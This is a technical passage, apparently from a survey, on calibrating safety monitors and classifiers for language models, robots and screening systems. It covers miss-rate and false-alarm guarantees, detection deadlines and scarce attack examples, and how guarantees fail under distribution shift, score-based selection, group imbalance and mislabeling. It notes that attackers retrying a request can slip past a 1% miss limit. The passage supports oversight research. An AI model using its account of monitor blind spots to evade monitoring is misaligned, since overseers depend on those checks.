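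They left e-valuator out of this test because it controls only false alarms, and they knew of no other language-model monitor with a guarantee on misses. Such guarantees exist for other alarms. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) controls the miss rate of a camera-based fire alarm and cites earlier work on robot warning systems. A developer could also adapt e-valuator by recording the highest likelihood ratio in each unsafe calibration output and choosing an alarm level that all but a few of them reach. The ordering argument for a fixed threshold also applies here, provided that none of these outputs were used to train the classifiers.

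### Detection before a deadline

Under these guarantees, an alarm at the last step counts as a detection. So an agent's monitor could meet a 1% limit on misses and still raise most of its alarms after the agent has sent a harmful email.

To guarantee timely detection, a developer can change what counts as a miss. For a deadline t, give each unsafe output the loss

L_t(λ) = 1 if all of s₁, …, s_t are at or above λ, and 0 otherwise

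An alarm after step t now counts as a miss. This loss never rises as λ rises, as the calibration rules require, because a higher λ can never delay an alarm. The developer replaces each output's lowest score with its lowest score up to step t, and CRC or UCB then guarantees detection by that step. None of the earlier language-model experiments uses this loss, but its validity follows from the same argument as before.

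In the phishing conversation, the lowest score overall is 0.07, but the lowest through turn 3 is 0.55. Any λ above 0.07 eventually catches it, but catching it by turn 3 requires a λ above 0.55.

In the 20-step model, a monitor that catches 90% of unsafe outputs at any step has a false alarm rate of 6%. Catching 90% by step 5 with a fixed threshold raises the rate to 49%. Most of those false alarms come after step 5, when the high threshold can no longer help meet the deadline. If the monitor uses that threshold only for the first five steps and then switches off, the false alarm rate is 16%. A threshold that drops after step 5 would give a rate between 16% and 49% and would still catch some late attacks.

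A similar guarantee can cover the average delay. Suppose an output has T steps and the monitor raises its alarm at step a. The loss is (a − 1)/T, or 1 if there is no alarm. This loss never rises with λ either, so CRC can keep its average below a limit. With 100 unsafe outputs and a limit of 0.4, the losses in the calibration set may add up to at most 39.4. CRC can't do this for the usual average delay, which counts only caught outputs, because that average can fall as the monitor gets worse.

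A single deadline for all outputs works poorly when harm begins at different times. If 10% of unsafe outputs look perfectly harmless until step 8, no useful threshold will catch 95% by step 5. The deadline can instead vary between outputs. Someone then has to mark it in each unsafe calibration output, but the monitor doesn't need it once deployed.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* does this for robots. A failed run counts as detected only if the first alarm comes at or before the failure time, which is the moment when the mistake becomes apparent or a human operator would take over. A Gemini model marked these times from video, at a cost of about one cent per failed run. Marking a time too late makes more alarms count as early. Moving every failure time two seconds later raised the detector's early-detection score on unfamiliar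 simulated tasks by 2.1 to 2.4 points out of 100.

### The shortage of unsafe examples

Only unsafe outputs count toward n when the tolerance applies to misses. With ε = 1% and δ = 10%, the developer needs 230 of them. If one output in 10,000 is unsafe, finding 230 takes about 2.3 million labeled outputs. CRC needs 99 unsafe outputs, which takes about a million labels.

Reading the lowest-scoring outputs first avoids most of the labeling needed to guarantee few false alarms, but it doesn't work for guaranteeing detection. The unsafe outputs that determine λ look safe, so they are scattered among the high-scoring outputs that reviewers would skip. If a company labels only what its current monitor flags, every unsafe example it finds will have scored below the current λ. Calibrating on those examples would put the estimated miss rate near zero, however many attacks the monitor had missed.

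Reviewers could label all the low-scoring outputs and a random 1% of the rest, giving each output in the random sample a weight of 100. But each missed attack in that sample then counts as 100, so the estimate is very noisy until reviewers have found many such attacks.

Training the verifier also uses up examples that calibration needs. A developer who trains on half of 300 unsafe outputs has 150 left for calibration, too few for a high-probability guarantee at a 1% tolerance.

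Most developers will therefore turn to red-team examples, which are attacks written by hired testers or other models. Producing 230 of these is easy compared with labeling millions of conversations. But the guarantee then covers only attacks like these, and real misuse may look different.

### A screening system with about 55 examples

*CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) gives an example of this shortage. The system screens orders to companies that make DNA and uses CRC to control the share of hazardous orders it misses. Hasan drew 200 hazardous and 400 harmless items from a public database and tested the system on ten biological families, leaving each one out of training and calibration in turn. After the splits, 51 to 58 hazardous items remained for calibration, 55.5 on average.

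CRC can't support a tolerance below 1/(n + 1), which is 1.77% for this average. Hasan's target for practical use is 0.1%, which needs 999 hazardous items for calibration, or 18 times as many. The full database has roughly 6,000, which would leave about 1,800 for calibration in each test. The high-probability guarantee would be harder to obtain, since with 55 items and δ = 10%, the exact binomial rule can't support a tolerance below 4.1%.

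At a tolerance of 5%, CRC allowed one miss among the calibration items. The system then missed none of the 138 hazardous items across the ten tests, and it flagged no harmless items in nine of those tests. These results can't show that the miss rate is close to 0.1%. The smallest family had only five hazardous test items, and a system that misses 45% of such items would catch all five about one time in 20. The 5% guarantee also didn't apply to these tests, because calibration never included the family being tested.

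Hasan concludes that the obstacle to a guaranteed low miss rate is calibration data, not algorithms, but more calibration data would not have helped in one of the paper's own tests. When the system used only sequence similarity, the scores of hazardous items from an unfamiliar family overlapped with those of harmless items, and CRC could meet the 5% tolerance only by flagging every harmless item in the test.

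### Calibrating without malicious examples

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSCS*, try to avoid the need for malicious examples. Their method accepts or rejects inputs to a language model one at a time, before the model answers. It uses an existing detector's scores and the stream of incoming inputs to estimate how likely an input with a given score is to be malicious. It accepts inputs as long as the estimated share of malicious ones among those accepted stays under a limit.

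The calculation is easier to follow in *SAFER* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a related method by the same researchers that handles inputs in batches. For an input with score w,

P(clean | w) = π f_clean(w) / f_all(w)

Here f_clean is the distribution of scores among known clean inputs, f_all is the distribution among all incoming inputs, and π is the share of incoming inputs that are clean. We can estimate f_clean and f_all without any malicious examples, but to estimate π without them we have to assume something about how malicious inputs score. This is because a batch with few malicious inputs can have the same score distribution as a batch with many that score like clean ones.

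*SAFER* assumes that no malicious input scores among the cleanest-looking ones. It estimates the number of clean inputs by counting those that look cleaner than 90% of known clean inputs and multiplying by ten. Suppose 900 of 1,000 inputs are clean. About 90 of them fall in that top tenth, which gives the correct estimate of 900. If five of the 100 malicious inputs also fall there, the estimate rises to 950, and the estimated number of malicious inputs drops from 100 to 50. The assumption therefore rules out the attacks that a developer most needs to count, those that the detector scores as completely unsuspicious.

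According to its abstract, *OSCS* provides control up to an excess that vanishes "under mild conditions". The method must also separate two unknown groups in unlabeled traffic, so it too needs some assumption about how malicious inputs score. Its guarantee is asymptotic, whereas those of CRC and UCB hold for any sample size.

The quantity that *SAFER* controls also differs from the missed detection rate. *SAFER* describes its false acceptance rate as the share of malicious inputs that the system accepts, but its formula gives the share of accepted inputs that are malicious. If one input in 10,000 is malicious, a system that accepts everything misses every attack, yet its rate under this formula is 0.01%, which meets a 1% limit. Such a limit is informative when attacks are common. The *OSCS* code runs on streams of 20,000 texts, which would contain about two attacks at a rate of one in 10,000.

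### Limiting both errors at once

A developer may want at most 10% false alarms and at most 10% misses. One threshold can satisfy both limits only if the verifier separates the two classes well enough, and the developer needs enough data to show that it does.

The calculation uses the two UCB rules together, with half of δ assigned to each error. Let λ_F be the highest threshold that passes the false-alarm limit and λ_M the lowest that passes the limit on misses. If λ_M ≤ λ_F, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold between them satisfies both limits. If λ_M > λ_F, no threshold passes both.

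In the 20-step model, a threshold with a false alarm rate of 10% misses 4% of unsafe outputs, so suitable thresholds exist. With 100 safe and 100 unsafe calibration outputs and δ = 10%, each rule allows four errors, but λ_F misses about 13% of unsafe outputs, so the developer will usually find no threshold that passes. With 1,000 of each, each rule allows 84 errors and λ_F misses about 6%, so calibration usually succeeds. A failure to find a threshold may therefore mean that the verifier is poor or that the calibration set is too small.

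The robot study on latent probing tested joint control of false alarms and early detection in 14 trials. Each trial used 66 to 90 successful and 92 to 120 failed runs for calibration, with δ = 10%. For each limit on false alarms, the researchers report the highest early-detection target that at least half of the trials could support. The last two columns give averages on new runs of familiar tasks.

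| False-alarm limit | Early-detection target | Trials with a threshold | False alarms | Caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 0 of 14 | – | – |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 10.4% | 58.1% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 15.2% | 68.2% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 31.1% | 84.5% |

Both limits held in every trial that produced a threshold, but much of the tolerance went unused. One reason is that the search starts from 40 points on a grid of thresholds and divides δ among them, so each test has to pass at 0.25%. Since both errors are monotone in λ, the simpler calculation with λ_F and λ_M needs only 5% for each. With 80 successful runs and a false-alarm limit of 20%, the 5% level would allow nine flagged runs instead of six.

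Dividing δ is unnecessary when moving the threshold in one direction reduces every type of error. In *When accuracy hides risk*, Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) study a program that watches gallbladder surgery and confirms that the surgeon has exposed the anatomy properly before cutting a duct. They set limits on premature confirmations and on wrong confirmations overall, in cases where experts disagreed, and in several subgroups. A stricter threshold reduces all of these errors, so they use the strictest threshold that any one limit requires. On 300 test videos, this reduced wrong confirmations in disputed cases from 8 of 39 to 2, but it also reduced the share of adequate cases confirmed on time from 35% to 10%.

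Joint limits also make it possible to bound the share of alarms that are real, which a single calibrated threshold can't do. If a fraction π of outputs is unsafe, the monitor catches at least a share β of them and at most a share α of safe outputs trigger an alarm, then, as the robot study shows, this share is at least

πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

If one output in 10,000 is unsafe, requiring at least 90% detection and at most 1% false alarms guarantees only that about 0.9% of alarms are real. A reviewer might have to read more than 100 alarms to find one real attack, even though the monitor meets both limits.

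When no threshold passes, the robot monitor abstains, and Gao likewise has agent monitors abstain at settings the data can't support. If any of its groups is too small, Xiang and colleagues' program never confirms. When the monitor for a language-model service abstains, the developer has to decide before launch whether to collect more examples, improve the verifier, loosen a limit or keep the model away from the risky task. If the developer dropped a limit without telling users, they would be relying on a guarantee that no longer holds.

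The monitor can also use both thresholds, each for a different action. It stops an output automatically when a score falls below λ_F, and sends it to a person or a slower checker when a score is below λ_M but not below λ_F. The false-alarm limit then applies to automatic stops, and the limit on misses applies to unsafe outputs that are neither stopped nor checked. With 100 safe and 100 unsafe calibration outputs in the 20-step model, the monitor would stop about 5% of safe outputs, send another 4% for checking and let about 5% of unsafe outputs through unchecked.

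## What the guarantees leave out

With 100 safe calibration outputs and a tolerance of 10%, reducing δ from 10% to 1% adds 2.5 steps to the mean wait in the 20-step model. The lower δ protects the developer only against an unlucky calibration set. The guarantee still holds only if later outputs come from the same source as the calibration outputs, nobody has picked them by their scores, and the labels are right.

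Suppose the danger scores of safe outputs rise by half a standard deviation after calibration, perhaps because new users ask about more sensitive topics.

| Rule, n = 100, ε = 10% | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|
| CRC | 9.9% | 33% |
| UCB, δ = 10% | 5.9% | 22% |
| UCB, δ = 1% | 4.0% | 16% |

After the change, all three rules have false alarm rates well above 10%. The stricter rules have lower rates only because they left more of the tolerance unused, and more calibration data removes this accidental margin. With 1,000 outputs and δ = 10%, the UCB rule's false alarm rate would rise to 30%.

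### When conditions change

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) measured such failures on email screening in *ConformalGuard*. They used the average guarantee to limit false alarms to 1% on legitimate emails from one public collection, then tested on legitimate emails from another. They also ran the test with the collections swapped. A fine-tuned BERT classifier flagged 2.1% of the new emails in one direction, and GPT-4o flagged 1.7% in the other. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed under 1% in both, so changing the source doesn't always push false alarms over the limit.

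They also bound the false alarm rate when the distribution of safe outputs changes. The rate is at most ε + d, where d is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to the same event. If 5% of safe outputs are now of a kind absent from calibration and the rest are unchanged, d is at most 5%, and a limit of 1% could become 6%. The bound is therefore of little use for small tolerances.

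Many systems instead limit the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. This share depends on how often the model is wrong overall, so a harder task alone can push it above the limit. In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) calibrated acceptance thresholds on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, for verifiers that judge the written reasoning of seven open models, then applied the thresholds to the same models' answers on other benchmarks. Across 72 combinations of model, benchmark and verifier signal, the error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 where the new task's overall error rate was above the target, and in none of the 27 where it was below. In the median combination, the error rate among accepted answers was 94% of the overall rate, so using the verifier was barely better than accepting every answer.

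Kotte moved thresholds between datasets for the same type of task, such as labeling names in two collections of text. The error rate among shown outputs exceeded the 10% target on 14 of 16 transfers. The models' overall error rate on the new data was between 40% and 84%. To get from 40% to 10%, a system has to withhold at least a third of its outputs, even if its score ranks them perfectly.

A false alarm limit avoids this problem, but it fails when the scores of safe outputs change, as in the email tests.

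### Recalibrating during deployment

Recalibrating on newly labeled outputs can restore the guarantee for future outputs that resemble them. The new calibration set must again be large enough for the chosen tolerance, and the guarantee does not cover outputs that the monitor checks between the change and the recalibration.

Kotte also tried adjusting the threshold after every output. This cut the number of configurations that missed the target under gradual change from 15 of 25 to 1. It still failed on 14 of the 16 transfers between datasets with all seven step sizes. Both results are hard to interpret because the printed formula lowers the acceptance threshold when errors exceed the target, which would let more outputs through.

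Without relying on that formula, Kotte also shows that a system that gets error labels only for the outputs it shows can't guarantee their error rate under arbitrary change, unless it shows nothing. Quality may drop at any time, and the system can detect this only by showing bad outputs. A version that also received labels for withheld outputs stayed within the target on all 16 transfers by withholding outputs whenever it lacked evidence that they were good enough.

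A rise in false alarms is much easier to notice than a rise in missed attacks, because the labels are easier to collect. Reviewers who read every alarm can count the false ones, and when almost all traffic is safe, the developer also knows roughly how many safe outputs there were, which is enough to notice that the rate has risen. Choosing a new λ requires more information, because once an alarm stops an output, nobody can see how low its score would have gone. The developer could let a random sample of flagged outputs finish where that is harmless, for example in a sandbox.

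Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that labels rarely arrive in real time, so a developer may discover a problem only after days or weeks. Leong tested a detector that needs no labels and raises an alarm when the distribution of the latest 100 scores differs too much from that of a reference sample. For four safety classifiers, it took about 40 prompts on average to detect a switch from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. Such an abrupt change is easy to detect, and it would not by itself raise a monitor's false alarm rate.

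The detector needs calibration too, and the same problem affects it. Leong set its alarm level on harmless prompts from one source, then tested it on a mixture that included general chat, code and creative writing. The main classifier's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixture brought it down to 2.6%.

Leong also tried to repair a calibration without new labels, by giving more weight to old examples that resembled the new traffic. For three of the four classifiers, this had almost no effect. The model that estimated the resemblance separated old inputs from new ones perfectly, so it gave every old example the same minimum weight. Compressing the inputs' internal representations to 32 numbers helped on the one type of change where Leong measured it. For Llama Guard, the method's answer then included the true label in 88.5% of cases, up from 55.5%, against a target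 of 90%. But the method has no guarantee, and a developer without labels couldn't tell whether it had worked.

### Outputs chosen for their scores

A developer can also use a verifier to pick the best of several answers. Balaji tested this with up to 32 candidates per problem and a threshold calibrated on answers that had not been selected this way. As the number of candidates grew, the error rate among accepted answers rose past the target in three of the four main combinations of model and signal. A wrong answer that scores well is rare in a single draw but more likely to appear among 32, and the verifier then tends to pick it.

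Calibrating on answers picked in the same way restores the guarantee, but in three of the four combinations the system then accepted at most 0.5% of answers.

People who repeat a harmful request until a response gets past the monitor are also selecting outputs by score. If the monitor misses 1% of harmful responses and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. The 1% limit on misses still holds for a single response, but an attacker needs only one of many to get through. A limit on false alarms doesn't limit this risk, and selecting safe outputs for good scores would only make false alarms rarer.

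### Thresholds that calibration rarely returns

Under a high-probability guarantee, a calibration that returns no usable threshold counts as a success. Balaji works out what this means for the users who do get a threshold. Suppose a procedure returns one with probability P. All its failures, which make up at most a fraction δ of calibrations, happen within that fraction P. So

P(threshold is wrong, given that the procedure returned one) ≤ δ/P

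With δ = 10%, up to half of the returned thresholds may be wrong when P = 20%, and all of them may be wrong when P is 10% or less.

Balaji simulated verifiers with bell-shaped scores, for which the true error is known, and drew 20,000 calibration sets per setting with δ = 10%. Three of the settings were:

| Verifier's AUROC | Calibration answers | Target error | Threshold returned | Wrong, all calibrations | Wrong, when returned |
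|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 154 | 12% | 56% | 0.14% | 0.3% |
| 0.71 | 154 | 8% | 0.5% | 0.26% | 52% |
| 0.76 | 78 | 11% | 0.4% | 0.25% | 69% |

In every setting, the procedure failed in at most 0.3% of all calibrations, far below the permitted 10%. But in the last row, when the procedure did return a threshold, there was a 69% chance that it was wrong. These wrong thresholds mostly missed the target by a small amount, with a median error rate of about 12% against a target of 11%.

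The procedure rarely returned a threshold because it tests each one only on the calibration answers that threshold would accept. It also divides δ among up to 20 candidate thresholds, so a 10% error target requires at least 51 accepted answers with no mistakes. On real GSM8K answers, with a target of three quarters of the model's overall error, the procedure returned a threshold in 10% of calibrations on average. Balaji raised this to 28% by fixing the candidates in advance and testing them in order, starting with one that accepts enough answers to have a chance of passing.

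This problem doesn't affect a plain false alarm limit with a fixed threshold. Once n passes its minimum, the exact binomial rule always returns a usable threshold (unless safe outputs tie at the lowest possible score), so P is 1 and δ/P equals δ.

When a monitor must limit both false alarms and misses, calibration may find no threshold that meets both limits. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, some pairs of limits had a threshold in only half of the trials. Because δ applies to all trials, including those with no threshold, δ = 10% would allow up to 20% of the returned thresholds to break a limit.

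### Groups behind an average

A monitor can meet its overall false-alarm limit while flagging most of one group's safe prompts. The smaller of the two prompt classifiers in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) flagged 4.3% of safe prompts on the main benchmarks, but 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages. If Indic languages made up 2% of a service's safe traffic and the classifier flagged 3.7% of the rest, the overall false-alarm rate would be 5%. False-alarm rates can vary as much by topic as by language. Leong's main classifier rated 62% of the prompts in a supposedly harmless creative-writing collection as unsafe.

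The overall limit only loosely restricts how bad this can get. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) uses Markov's inequality to show that if the average error rate is at most ε, at most a share s of inputs can have an error rate above ε/s. With a tolerance of 1%, at most a tenth of safe outputs can be of kinds that the monitor flags more than 10% of the time. By the same argument, a group that makes up 2% of safe outputs can have a false alarm rate of up to 50%.

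Setting a separate threshold for each group fixes this but divides the calibration data, which delays the alarms. Suppose a developer has 1,000 safe outputs, 100 in each of ten languages, and all ten languages have the same score distribution. With ε = δ = 10%, one shared UCB threshold gives a mean wait of 7.4 steps in the 20-step model, and ten separate thresholds give 9.3. With separate thresholds, the chance that at least one language exceeds its limit is still about 45%. Using δ = 1% for each language keeps that chance below 10% but increases the mean wait to 11.8 steps.

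In their surgery study, Xiang and colleagues compared average and high-probability guarantees for separate groups. The program confirmed 11 of 62 adequate cases on time with group thresholds set by the average guarantee, compared with 6 under the high-probability guarantee. But when they repeated the calibration on resampled data, the thresholds from the average guarantee broke at least one limit in 19% to 32% of the repeats.

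Another option is to use the strictest group's threshold for everyone, as in the surgery program. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proves that the limit then holds in every group, provided that each group has enough examples to support a threshold. In a monitor, one rare language with too few examples could therefore disable the alarm for all users.

*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) used groups of 32 to 355 calibration examples and found that thresholds were unstable for the smallest. Its method moves each group's threshold toward the overall one, more strongly for smaller groups. This makes thresholds more stable, but the guarantee for each individual group no longer holds, and the smallest groups have the least protection.

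### Errors in the safety labels

Calibration assumes the labels are correct. If reviewers mark some attacks as safe, those attacks enter the safe calibration set with very low scores and use up the false alarms that the rule allows. With 1,000 outputs labeled safe, ε = 1% and δ = 10%, the exact rule allows five flagged outputs. If all five are mislabeled attacks, the mean false alarm rate on truly safe outputs drops from 0.6% to 0.1%. The false alarm limit still holds, but the monitor reacts later and misses more attacks.

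Random label errors usually have this cautious effect, because they make the system look worse in calibration than it is. *IntroConformal* (2026) measured the effect for a method that filters out unreliable claims in image descriptions, with an error target of 10%. Randomly flipping 15% of the calibration labels reduced the true error from 5.4% to below 0.1%, but raised abstention from 25% to 77%. Systematic errors could instead make the threshold too loose, according to the paper.

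For a monitor, this could happen if reviewers tend to mark harmless but alarming conversations as unsafe. These conversations are then left out of the safe calibration set, so the set has a smaller share of them than real traffic does. If reviewers wrongly reject half of the low-scoring safe outputs, the true false alarm rate will be about twice what the developer calculates.

Automated labeling can produce systematic errors too. Leong had GPT-4o paraphrase harmful prompts and kept the label "harmful" for the paraphrases. In a manual check of 50 of them, about 14% to 20% were refusals by GPT-4o. A developer who used such a set to limit missed detections would get many needless alarms. Suppose 14 of 100 supposedly unsafe outputs are harmless refusals with high scores. At a tolerance of 10%, CRC allows nine misses, so λ has to be high enough to flag at least five refusals, even if the monitor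 already catches every real attack.

If label errors are random and their rate is known, a developer can correct for them. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) corrects for them in image classifiers by treating the observed score distribution as a mixture of correctly and randomly labeled examples and subtracting the random part. The subtraction works poorly when the tolerance is small, because a slight mistake in the assumed error rate can be as large as the tolerance.

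It is safer to have a second reviewer check every output that scores near or below the planned threshold, including those labeled unsafe. This takes far less work than relabeling the whole set, and labeling mistakes among the high-scoring outputs hardly affect a false alarm limit.
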